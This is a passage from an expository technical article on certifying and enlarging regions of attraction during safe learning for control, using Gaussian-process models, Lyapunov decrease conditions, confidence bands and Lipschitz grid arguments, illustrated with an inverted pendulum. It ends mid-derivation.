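# Certifying and enlarging a region of attraction during learning with Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

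## Regions of attraction, Lyapunov functions and the learning problem

An inverted pendulum is a rod with a mass at its top end and a motor at its hinge. The motor has to keep the rod upright. If the motor is weak and the rod tilts past a certain angle, gravity pulls harder than the motor can push, and the pendulum falls whatever the controller does. To improve by practice on the real machine, a controller has to try states and actions it has no data about, and near that angle one bad trial ends in a fall.

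Since 2016, researchers in control theory and machine learning have used data to compute a safe set of states, from which a machine can return to its target, and have let the controller practise only there. They model how the machine moves with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that includes a measure of its own uncertainty. They also use a Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy whose steady fall proves that the machine will settle at the target. More data make the model more certain, which allows a larger safe set and gives the controller more room to collect data.

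### States from which the pendulum can return

The pendulum moves according to

$$ml^2\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - \lambda\dot\theta + u,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the gravitational acceleration, $\lambda$ a friction coefficient and $u$ the torque of the motor. The gravity term grows with the lean until the rod is horizontal. A motor with a greatest torque $\bar u$ can push a resting pendulum back up only where $\bar u$ exceeds $mgl|\sin\theta|$. The pendulum that Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, use as a running example weighs 0.676 kg and is 0.45 m long, so gravity's torque peaks at about 2.98 newton-metres. They cap the motor at a half, a quarter and an eighth of that. Setting $\sin\theta$ equal to these fractions puts the point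 of no return, for a pendulum at rest, at 30, about 14.5 and about 7 degrees.

Whether a controller can bring the pendulum back upright depends on the pendulum's angular velocity as well as its angle. A controller that can recover a pendulum leaning five degrees and swinging inward may fail at the same angle if the pendulum is swinging outward fast. The state $x$ is therefore the pair $(\theta, \dot\theta)$, and the target is the state in which both are zero.

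A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps each state $x$ to a control action $u = \pi(x)$; "controller" means the same. A common policy for the pendulum is the linear quadratic regulator, which applies a torque proportional to angle and speed, with gains that minimise a quadratic cost on a linearised model. Once the policy is fixed there is nothing left to choose. The state determines the action, and state and action determine what happens next. Control engineers call this combination of machine and policy the closed-loop system. In discrete time, with $f$ for the dynamics, it reads

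$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

Demirhan Coskun and colleagues' regulator stabilises the upright position from any starting state if torque is unlimited, but only from nearby states if there is a torque limit.

A region of attraction for a given policy is a set of states from which the system converges to the target without ever leaving the set. The largest such set is the true region of attraction. A certified region is a set that some method has shown to lie inside the true one, with certainty or with a stated probability.

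Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety through the region of attraction. For example, a self-driving car should always be able to return to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, instead call a system safe if it never enters a designated unsafe set, which does not require it to be able to return. The ability to return is useful for a learner, however, because after an exploratory action it can hand control back to a policy that works, wait until the machine is near the target, and try something else. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a flying vehicle that first only hovers, then flies slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and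 flies fast only when it has the data for it. A region of attraction does not by itself guarantee that the system avoids obstacles as it returns, but because the system never leaves the region, it is enough that the region contains none.

The safe set depends on the policy because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues put it, "Safety is a property of states under a fixed policy". For example, a controller tuned for a pendulum lighter than the real one pushes too weakly, so it fails to recover from leans that a stronger push would correct. A better policy can therefore enlarge the region of attraction without any change to the machine. But an update that improves performance near the target may also shrink the region, making some previously safe states unsafe.

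### Lyapunov functions and level sets

Nobody can check a region of attraction directly, since that would mean running the system from every state for all time, but an energy argument can avoid this. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) starts with a hanging pendulum with friction coefficient $b$. Its trajectories have no convenient formula, but its total energy changes at the rate $-b\dot\theta^2$, which is never positive. Since the energy cannot rise and has a lowest value, and the pendulum can stay only at a point of rest, the pendulum must come to rest.

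An inverted pendulum under control has no such ready-made quantity, because upright is where its potential energy is highest. A Lyapunov function supplies a substitute. It is a function $v$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along the motion of the system. For discrete time, the fall is the decrease condition

$$v(f(x, \pi(x))) < v(x).$$

A Lyapunov candidate is a proposed Lyapunov function whose decrease has not yet been checked. The level set $V(c)$ contains all states where $v$ is at most $c$.

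The central theorem applies when the dynamics, the policy and $v$ are continuous, $c > 0$, and $V(c)$ is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, if the decrease condition holds at every state of $V(c)$ except the target, then $V(c)$ is a region of attraction. It is therefore enough to test a single step from each state, rather than infinitely long trajectories.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives a full proof, and the argument is short. If the state starts in $V(c)$, one step lowers $v$, so $v$ is still at most $c$ and the state is still in $V(c)$. The same holds for every later step, so the system never leaves. The values of $v$ keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit $\ell$. If $\ell$ were positive, the trajectory would stay among states with $\ell \le v \le c$, a closed and bounded set that excludes the target.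 On that set the drop in $v$ over one step is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value $\gamma > 0$. Each step would then lower $v$ by at least $\gamma$, and after finitely many steps $v$ would be below $\ell$, which is impossible. So $\ell$ is zero, and because only the target has $v = 0$, the state converges to the target.

The theorem requires $v$ to fall across a whole level set because a state where $v$ falls can lead to one where it rises. For example, take $v = x^2$ and a system whose next state is $-0.8x$ if $x$ is positive and $1.5x$ if $x$ is negative. At every positive state, $v$ falls to 64 percent of its value, yet none of these states is safe. From 0.9 the system moves to −0.72, then to −1.08, −1.62 and further from zero. The level sets of $x^2$ are intervals around zero, so each contains negative states, where $v$ rises, and the theorem correctly certifies none of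 them.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, use "decrease region" for the set of states where $v$ falls, and state that every level set $V(c)$ inside it is a region of attraction. A trajectory could leave $V(c)$ only by reaching a value of $v$ above $c$, but every step from inside lowers $v$. Certification is therefore a search for the largest $c$ for which the decrease condition holds throughout $V(c)$. The certified region takes its shape from $v$, so a quadratic $v$ yields an ellipse whatever the shape of the true region.

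In discrete time, the level sets of a valid Lyapunov function can be disconnected. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) contains a stable linear system with a Lyapunov function none of whose level sets is connected. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that the theorem's conditions make $v$ quasiconvex, which would mean that its level sets are convex, but this is too strong. For example, the system $x_{t+1} = 0.1x_t$ jumps over the ripples in $v = x^2(2 + \sin 20x)$, so $v$ falls at every step even though some of its level sets come in several pieces. Berkenkamp and colleagues separately assume that the gradient of $v$ vanishes only at the target, which keeps the level sets connected, but the proof above doesn't need this assumption.

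Finding a suitable $v$ is hard in general. For a linear closed loop $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ there is a recipe. Try $v = x^\top P x$. Its change over one step is $x^\top(A^\top P A - P)x$, so one picks any positive-definite matrix $Q$ and solves

$$A^\top P A - P = -Q$$

for $P$. As Bof and colleagues prove, a positive-definite solution exists for every such $Q$ exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$ are below one in absolute value. They also show that the same $v$ works close to the target for a nonlinear system whose linear part is $A$, because the nonlinear remainder shrinks faster than the linear part as the state approaches zero. How close is "close" the recipe leaves open.

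Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a running cost, offers another candidate for the Lyapunov function $v$. A policy's total future cost from state $x$ equals the cost of the current step plus the total future cost from the next state. If the cost is positive at every state other than the target, this total falls at each step until the target is reached, so it can serve as $v$.

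### Lipschitz constants and Gaussian processes

So far we have assumed that $f$ is known. When it is not, we must ask how far we can extrapolate from an examined state to its neighbours, and how much we know about $f$.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function bounds how much its value can change per unit of change in its input:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|.$$

For $v = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is 2, since $|x^2 - y^2| = |x + y||x - y|$ and $|x+y|$ is at most 2. If $v$ is 0.5 at some state, then it lies between 0.48 and 0.52 at every state within 0.01 of it, so those states don't need to be checked separately. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume such constants for the dynamics and consider only policies that also have one, a class that includes certain neural networks. Safe learning needs some assumption of this kind, because in a system with jumps the slightest change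 of policy can produce entirely different behaviour, and data from visited states carry no information about neighbouring states.

Gaussian process regression addresses the second question by estimating an unknown function from measurements of it. It treats the function's values at different inputs as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. For each input $z$ (here a state-action pair), it returns a mean $\mu(z)$ as the prediction and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ as the prediction's uncertainty.

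The kernel $k(z, z')$ fixes how strongly the values at two inputs go together before any data arrive. With $n$ measurements $y$ at inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and noise of variance $s^2$, the formulas for a function with prior mean zero are

$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + s^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z),$$

where $k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the measured inputs, $K_n$ holds the kernel values among the measured inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

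For example, suppose there is a single measurement, with $k(z,z) = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.01$. At the measured input, the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.1. At an input whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.5, it drops only to about 0.87, and the prediction moves roughly halfway towards the measured value. At an input whose kernel value is zero, neither changes. The formula for $\sigma_n$ does not contain the measured values $y$, so for a given kernel one can compute beforehand how much any planned measurement will reduce the uncertainty at each input.

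The kernel also encodes assumptions about the dynamics. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, model the error in their pendulum equations with the product of a linear kernel and a Matérn kernel, a standard family for functions of limited smoothness. The product describes functions that are twice differentiable and that, with high probability, grow no faster than linearly. Stronger assumptions speed up learning, but the guarantee is void if they are false. A band that contains the true dynamics with high probability also requires scaling $\sigma$ by a confidence multiplier $\beta$.

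### The learning problem

The problem that Berkenkamp and colleagues set in 2017 splits the dynamics in two:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t).$$

The prior model $h$ is known, for instance from the laws of mechanics, and the Gaussian process must learn the unknown error $g$ from experiments. Each experiment drives the system to a state $x$, applies an action $u$, and records the next state with some measurement noise. Subtracting $h(x,u)$ from the recorded state gives a noisy sample of $g$. The system is deterministic, and the learner can observe the full state. Noise enters only through the measurements, so the formulation doesn't cover random disturbances to the system, such as gusts of wind.

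The goal is to learn a policy that brings the system to the target at low cost. During learning, exploratory actions must not take the system out of the true region of attraction, and policy changes must not shrink that region. However, the region's boundary is unknown, and locating it requires data from inside the region.

A region computed from $h$ alone can be unsafe for the real system. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated a 0.15 kg pendulum and limited its torque so that it could not recover from beyond 30 degrees. Their prior model ignored friction and set the mass at 0.10 kg. The torque that just holds the real pendulum at 30 degrees would hold the lighter one at almost 49 degrees, so a region computed from the model can include leans from which the real pendulum falls. In their simulation, the prior model's region did include unsafe states.

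A system with one unknown number shows how learning can enlarge the certified region. Tedrake considers $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$ in continuous time, where the decrease condition requires that the time derivative of $v$ be negative. With $v = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, that derivative is $-x^2 + \alpha x^4$, which is negative wherever $0 < |x| < 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1$, the certified region is the interval from −1 to 1, which is also the true region of attraction. If $\alpha$ is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the condition must hold for the worst case, $\alpha = 1.5$, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.82. Data that narrowed the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 would widen the interval to about ±0.95 without any change to the machine or the policy. With a Gaussian process, data can narrow the uncertainty about an entire unknown function in the same way.

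Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy $\pi_0$ that brings the system back to the target from a small region around it, the initial safe set. They argue that most models are accurate locally and get worse as the state grows, so a controller designed on $h$ should work near the target. According to the 2016 paper, it does if the prior closed loop is stable there and the error has zero slope at the target. In the paper's pendulum example, the initial safe set covers leans of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. The method cannot be used on a machine that no one can yet stabilise, and Kushwaha and Biron count the assumption of a known, safe initial policy as a drawback.

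The 2016 problem is simpler than the 2017 one. It is set in continuous time with a fixed policy, and the only goal is to determine how large the region of attraction is. The general formulation is still in use. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also adds a Gaussian-process error term to a known model, in this case a linear approximation that some controller can stabilise, and learns the error online under stability and constraint guarantees. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents the Lyapunov approach alongside an alternative, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which also learns a safe region together with a Gaussian-process model.

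### A one-dimensional example

A system small enough for mental arithmetic will help with the steps that follow. Its state $x$ and its action $u$ are single numbers between −1 and 1, the target is zero, and

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t, \qquad \pi(x) = -x, \qquad v(x) = x^2.$$

Under this policy the next state is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, so the closed loop halves the state at every step, for example from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. The Lyapunov function falls from $x^2$ to $0.25x^2$, a drop of $0.75x^2$. This is the matrix recipe with $A = 0.5$, $P = 1$ and $Q = 0.75$. The drop is positive everywhere except at the target, so every level set up to $V(1)$, the interval from −1 to 1, is a region of attraction.

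Under some other policies, no interval around zero is a region of attraction. With $u = 0$ the state stays where it is, so it never leaves the interval but never reaches the target either. With $u = x$ the state grows by half at every step and leaves the interval from any start except zero. A single exploratory action can also take the state out of the interval. At $x = 0.8$, $u = 0.4$ moves the state to 1, the edge of the interval, and any larger action moves it outside.

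If $f$ is known exactly, nothing more is needed. But when a learner knows the next state only up to some error, the drop in $v$ has to be large enough to outweigh the effect of that error. The drop is 0.48 at $x = 0.8$ but only 0.0075 at $x = 0.1$, and it is zero at the target, which is one reason the initial safe set has to cover the states closest to zero.

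## Bounding the Lyapunov decrease with a Gaussian process

The decrease condition concerns $v$, but a Gaussian process predicts the dynamics, so a learner has to work out how much an error in the predicted dynamics can change $v$. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues did this for continuous time, where the calculation is exact. Their 2017 method works in discrete time and is somewhat less accurate.

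### Continuous time

Take a one-dimensional system under a fixed policy, and write $h(x)$ and $g(x)$ for the prior model and its unknown error at the action $\pi(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\dot v(x) = v'(x)\,\bigl(h(x) + g(x)\bigr).$$

At any given state, $v'(x)$ and $h(x)$ are plain numbers, so $\dot v$ is affine in $g$: a constant times $g(x)$, plus another constant. A normal variable stays normal when one scales and shifts it. If the Gaussian process, after $n-1$ measurements, predicts $g(x)$ with mean $\mu_{n-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{n-1}(x)$, then $\dot v(x)$ is also normal, with

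$$\text{mean } v'(x)\bigl(h(x) + \mu_{n-1}(x)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{standard deviation } |v'(x)|\,\sigma_{n-1}(x).$$

The upper end of the band is the mean plus $\beta$ standard deviations, and a state passes if this is below zero.

For example, suppose the learner knows only the $-x$ part of Tedrake's system $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$ and uses $v = \tfrac12 x^2$. At $x = 0.6$, the Gaussian process predicts that the missing term is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $\dot v$ has mean $0.6 \times (-0.6 + 0.2) = -0.24$ and standard deviation 0.03. With $\beta = 3$, the upper bound on $\dot v$ is −0.15, which is negative, so the state passes. The factor $v'(x) = 0.6$ is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. In one dimension, a state passes exactly when the velocity points towards zero for every value of the missing term within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction.

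In several dimensions the gradient matters, because an error of at most $\beta\sigma_i$ in each coordinate $i$ shifts $\dot v$ by at most $\beta\sum_i |\partial v/\partial x_i|\,\sigma_i$. A pendulum's angle changes at the rate $\dot\theta$ by definition, so only its acceleration is uncertain, and any error in the acceleration is multiplied by $|\partial v/\partial\dot\theta|$. Where this derivative is zero, the learner can compute $\dot v$ without any data.

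The 2016 method assumes that the target is an equilibrium of the real system, so that $h$ and $g$ are both zero there. If the unknown error pushed the system off the target, one could not prove convergence to it with any amount of data, but might still prove that the system stays nearby. The method also needs measurements of $\dot x$, which most machines don't supply. One can estimate $\dot x$ from successive states, but this magnifies sensor noise. For example, if angle readings are 0.01 seconds apart and each is off by up to 0.001 radians, the estimated speed can be off by 0.2 radians per second.

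### Discrete time

A discrete-time method needs only the states themselves, but $v(f(x,u))$ is a nonlinear function of the uncertain next state. If the next state is normally distributed and $v(x) = x^2$, then $v(f(x,u))$ isn't normally distributed, and for a general $v$ its distribution has no convenient formula. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues called the discrete-time variant analytically intractable and suggested approximating the distribution.

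A year later they avoided the distribution altogether. Let $\mu_{n-1}(x,u)$ now stand for the predicted next state, prior model included, and $\sigma_{n-1}(x,u)$ for the sum of the standard deviations of its coordinates. Suppose that the true next state lies within $\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$ of the prediction, adding up the errors in all coordinates. If $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$, then

$$|v(f(x,u)) - v(\mu_{n-1}(x,u))| \;\le\; L_v\,\|f(x,u) - \mu_{n-1}(x,u)\|_1 \;\le\; L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u).$$

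So $v$ of the next state lies in the interval

$$Q_n(x,u) = \bigl[\,v(\mu_{n-1}(x,u)) \pm L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u)\,\bigr].$$

If the upper end of the confidence interval for $v$ at the next state is below $v(x)$, the step lowers $v$. To certify a region, this condition must hold at every state in a level set of $v$, which requires a grid of test points and an extra margin to cover the states between them.

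In the one-dimensional example, with $v = x^2$ and $L_v = 2$, suppose that $x = 0.6$ and $u = -0.6$, and that the predicted next state is $\mu = 0.3$ with $\beta\sigma = 0.02$. Then $v(\mu) = 0.09$ and the error term is $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$, so the interval for $v$ at the next state is [0.05, 0.13]. Since $v(x) = 0.36$, the step lowers $v$ by at least 0.23. The next state lies between 0.28 and 0.32, so the exact range of $v$ is about [0.078, 0.102]. The Lipschitz interval is more than three times as wide because $L_v = 2$ is the slope of $x^2$ at the edge of the state space, whereas the slope near 0.3 is about 0.6.

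This loss hardly matters at $x = 0.6$, but it matters closer to the target. At $x = 0.1$ with $u = -0.1$ and the same $\beta\sigma$, the prediction is 0.05 and the interval is [−0.0375, 0.0425]. The upper end is above $v(x) = 0.01$, so the test fails to certify the state, even though the next state lies between 0.03 and 0.07, where $v$ is at most 0.0049. In this example, the Lipschitz interval certifies a state only if $\beta\sigma < 0.375x^2$, while the exact range would certify it whenever $\beta\sigma < 0.5|x|$. At $x = 0.1$ these limits are 0.00375 and 0.05. Berkenkamp and colleagues use local Lipschitz constants of $v$ in their experiments, which closes much of this gap without weakening the guarantee.

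### How wide the band must be

For one normal variable, about two standard deviations on either side cover 95 percent of the probability. A certificate needs more than that, because it relies on the band at every state of a region and after every measurement. The true error $g$ is also a fixed function, and nobody drew it from the learner's Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume a "well-calibrated" model, meaning that for some $\beta_n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the band contains the true dynamics at all states, all actions and all steps at once. The safety argument accepts any model with this property. For Gaussian processes, they obtain it from an assumption about $g$ and another about the noise, with

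$$\beta_n = B_g + 4\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The number $B_g$ limits how complicated $g$ may be. Each kernel $k$ has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums $\sum_i \alpha_i k(z_i, \cdot)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$, and the assumption is that $g$ has norm at most $B_g$. This limits both the size of $g$ and how fast it varies:

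$$|g(z) - g(z')| \le B_g\sqrt{k(z,z) + k(z',z') - 2k(z,z')}.$$

For example, if $k(z,z) = k(z',z') = 1$ and $k(z,z') = 0.98$, then $g(z)$ and $g(z')$ differ by at most $0.2B_g$. If the kernel is differentiable, the norm bound $B_g$ also gives a Lipschitz constant for $g$.

The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, which means that, given all earlier measurements, each error $\varepsilon$ satisfies $E[e^{\lambda\varepsilon}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/2}$ for every real number $\lambda$. The error then has mean zero, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, or rarer. Zero-mean noise whose magnitude never exceeds $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ meets this condition. The condition rules out constant bias, such as that of a sensor that always reads one degree too high.

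The information capacity $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information about $g$ that $n$ rounds of measurement could provide, over all choices of inputs. For a given set of inputs with kernel matrix $K$, the information is $\tfrac12\ln\det(I + K/s^2)$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance. With $k(z,z) = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.01$, one measurement provides 2.31 nats. Measuring again at the same input adds only 0.34, while measuring at an unrelated input adds another 2.31. A smooth kernel makes the values of $g$ at nearby inputs strongly correlated, so new measurements soon add little information. For the squared exponential kernel on a bounded domain of dimension $d$, $\gamma_n$ grows only like $(\ln n)^{d+1}$. A system with $q$ state coordinates provides $q$ measurements per step, and $\gamma_n$ must account for all of them.

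$\beta_n$ rises slowly as data come in. At an input the learner measures repeatedly, $\sigma$ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements, so the product $\beta_n\sigma$ shrinks.

### Where the formula comes from

The bound comes from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), which studies how to find the best of infinitely many options from noisy trials. A Gaussian process's prediction is a weighted sum of the measured values, so its error has one part due to noise in those values and another that would remain even if they were exact. The second part is at most $B_g\sigma(z)$, which explains the first term of $\beta_n$.

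The noise part is harder to bound because the learner picks each input after seeing earlier results, so the inputs depend on earlier noise and can't be treated as fixed in advance. Chowdhury and Gopalan construct a non-negative quantity from the accumulated noise whose expected value never exceeds 1, however the learner chooses its inputs. By Markov's inequality, this quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and a further argument extends the bound to all steps together. Taking logarithms produces the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ and a log-determinant term that $\gamma_n$ bounds.

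The 2017 control paper has 4 where their theorem has $\sqrt2$, which by itself would only make the band wider than necessary. But the two papers also compute $\sigma$ differently. For the noise variance $s^2$, Chowdhury and Gopalan use a number close to 1, while Berkenkamp and colleagues use $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. To apply the theorem to the second choice, one can divide the kernel by $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The noise term then becomes about $\sqrt{2(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$, without the factor $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. The published formula is at least this large only if $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is above roughly 0.35. For smaller noise, the theorem does not support a band as narrow as the formula gives. The units are another reason to doubt the factor $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. Since $\sigma$ already has the units of $g$, $\beta$ should be a pure number, but this factor makes it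 depend on whether one measures in metres or millimetres.

With $B_g = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 0.1$, $\gamma_n = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the published formula gives $\beta \approx 3.0$, while the rescaled theorem gives 7.9. Raising the confidence level by lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the rescaled theorem's value only to 8.5.

The 2016 paper relies on an older theorem for bounded noise. It also writes the multiplier as $\beta_n^{1/2}$, so its $\beta_n$ is the square of the multiplier meant here:

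$$\beta_n^{1/2} = \sqrt{2B_g + 300\,\gamma_n\ln^3(n/\delta)}.$$

For the same numbers and $n = 50$, this is about 1,400. No practical experiment could shrink $\sigma$ enough to compensate, and both papers' experiments set the multiplier to 2 instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this shortcut can cause safety violations.

### The norm bound and newer bands

The theorem takes $B_g$ as given, and data can't confirm it, because a narrow spike between two measured inputs can make the norm of $g$ arbitrarily large without changing any measurement. According to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), finding a valid bound "remains largely unsolved". *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines methods that use the same kind of band to tune a controller's parameters, and concludes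 that nobody can currently ensure their safety in practice while it rests on a numerical bound for the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes estimating the norm from data. An estimate that is too high makes the learner overcautious, and one that is too low can make it unsafe.

This seems to me the weakest point in the statistical half of the certificate, and recent work has improved the rest of the band without changing it.

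*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) bounds the two parts of the error separately. It multiplies $B_g$ by $\tilde\sigma$, which is smaller than $\sigma$ because it leaves out the share that comes from noise. For example, after one measurement with $k(z,z) = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.01$, $\sigma$ at the measured input is about 0.1 but $\tilde\sigma$ is about 0.01, so overestimating $B_g$ widens the error bound there by about a tenth as much. The paper gives versions of the noise term for several kinds of noise, including noise for which only the variance is known.

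Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, do without probability. If no measurement error exceeds $\bar w$, their band for a single output again has the form $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$, with

$$\beta^2 = B_g^2 + \frac{n\bar w^2}{s^2} - y^\top(K_n + s^2 I)^{-1}y.$$

The first two terms limit the complexity of $g$ and the size of the noise, and the last subtracts the part of that limit that the measurements $y$ already account for. Every positive value of the free parameter $s$ gives a valid band, and optimizing a separate value for each measurement gives the tightest band that the assumptions allow. This band remains valid for biased and even adversarial errors, as long as they stay within $\bar w$. Either band could replace $\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}$ in the Lipschitz argument, which needs only a bound on the distance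 between the prediction and the true next state.

### Intersecting the intervals

A new measurement can raise the upper end of the interval $Q_n$ at some states. Far from the new data, $\sigma$ barely changes, while $\beta_n$ increases and the mean may shift. The upper end can then exceed $v(x)$ at a state that satisfied the decrease condition one step earlier, which would shrink the certified region even though the learner has more data.

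Berkenkamp and colleagues prevent this by keeping the intersection of all intervals so far, $C_n = C_{n-1} \cap Q_n$. If the interval at $x = 0.6$ is first [0.05, 0.13] and then [0.07, 0.15], the learner keeps [0.07, 0.13], which is narrower than both. Taking the intersection doesn't reduce the confidence, because the band holds at all steps at once with probability $1-\delta$, and a value that lies in every interval also lies in their intersection. If each interval instead had a separate 5 percent risk of error, the risks would add up.

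The ends of $C_n$ can therefore only move inward, if they move at all. The starting interval $C_0$ contains all real numbers, except at state-action pairs in the initial safe set. There, its upper end is low enough for the pair to pass from the beginning, so uncertain early predictions can't make a pair already known to be safe fail. If an intersection is empty, either an assumption is false, perhaps because $B_g$ is too small, or the unlucky event of probability $\delta$ has occurred.

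### Uncertain dynamics and random dynamics

The machine is deterministic, so chance affects only the measurements and, through them, where the band lies. If a hundred laboratories each ran the whole learning process with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most about five to get a band that misses the true dynamics somewhere. In the other laboratories, every state in the certified region returns to the target every time. Where the band does miss, some certified state may fail to return, and it will then fail on every attempt because the dynamics are fixed.

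In a Bayesian reading, the dynamics are a draw from the Gaussian process. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) requires $\dot v < 0$ for every function within the band, much as the 2016 method does, but its probability of $1-\delta$ is "over the GP distribution". This probability is the share of systems possible under the model for which the region is safe, so it is informative about a particular machine only if the prior described that machine reasonably well. The review of predictive control recommends non-Bayesian bounds where safety guarantees must be robust.

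In *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Forward Models*, Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) first treat the mean prediction as the true dynamics and find a ball around the target within which every step brings the state closer. This guarantee doesn't account for the difference between the mean prediction and the real system's behavior.

Vinogradska and colleagues then use the full predictive distribution, drawing each next state at random from it. The system can now move differently each time it visits the same state, which treats the uncertainty as a disturbance that never goes away. Convergence over unlimited time can't be guaranteed, because normally distributed disturbances are unbounded and one will eventually push the system out of any ball around the target. They instead look for starting states from which the system is in a target region at a set time $T$ with probability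 at least $1-\lambda$. They computed such regions for a pendulum and for a car on a hill, with $T$ equal to 100 seconds, and the results matched random simulations. But the guarantee also requires a bound on the numerical error, and computing that bound at this horizon was beyond their computing resources.

Convergence becomes possible again if the disturbance fades out at the target. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study known systems of this kind in continuous time. They train a neural network as the Lyapunov candidate and check it with a verifier, a program that proves a condition over a whole set of states or returns a state where it may fail. The condition is that the expected rate of change of $v$ is negative everywhere in the level set $V(c)$ except at the target. A path starting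 at $x_0$ then stays in the level set and converges with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{v(x_0)}{c}.$$

This again follows from Markov's inequality. If $v$ does not rise on average, the chance that it ever climbs from $v(x_0)$ to $c$ is at most $v(x_0)/c$. From a state where $v$ is a tenth of $c$, the system therefore returns with probability at least 90 percent. At the edge of the level set, $v(x_0) = c$, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

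This probability applies separately to each excursion. If a learner made a hundred excursions to states with a 95 percent chance of return, restarting after each loss, it could expect to lose the machine up to five times. Under the certificate of Berkenkamp and colleagues, all hundred excursions share a single 5 percent risk that the confidence band was wrong from the start.

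## From grid points to a whole region: the discretization and Lipschitz argument

Let $u_n(x,\pi(x))$ denote the upper end of the interval $C_n$ for $v$ at the next state. Certifying a level set requires $u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x)$ at every state $x$ in the set except the target, but the set contains infinitely many states, so they can't be checked one by one.

Searching for the worst state, where $u_n(x,\pi(x)) - v(x)$ is largest, and checking only that one is unreliable, because this function can have many local maxima and an optimizer that stops at the wrong one can miss a failure. Algebraic methods can check a whole region at once, but only for restricted classes of functions, such as polynomials. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid such restrictions by testing a finite grid of states and using Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification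 of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, do the same for known dynamics.

The grid points must satisfy a stricter decrease condition than the ordinary one, so that the states between them also satisfy the ordinary one. Suppose the change in $v$ over one step can vary by up to 6 per unit of distance. At a state 0.01 from a grid point, the change can then differ by up to 0.06 from the change at the grid point. If $v$ falls by 0.05 at the grid point, it may still rise by 0.01 at that state, but a fall of 0.07 guarantees a fall of at least 0.01 there. The extra decrease required at grid points is called the Lipschitz margin.

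### How large the margin must be

The covering radius $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance in the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates. On a line, grid points spaced 0.02 apart give a covering radius of 0.01.

Take any state $x$ and let $[x]$ be its nearest grid point. The learner wants to know the true change at $x$,

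$$v(f(x,\pi(x))) - v(x),$$
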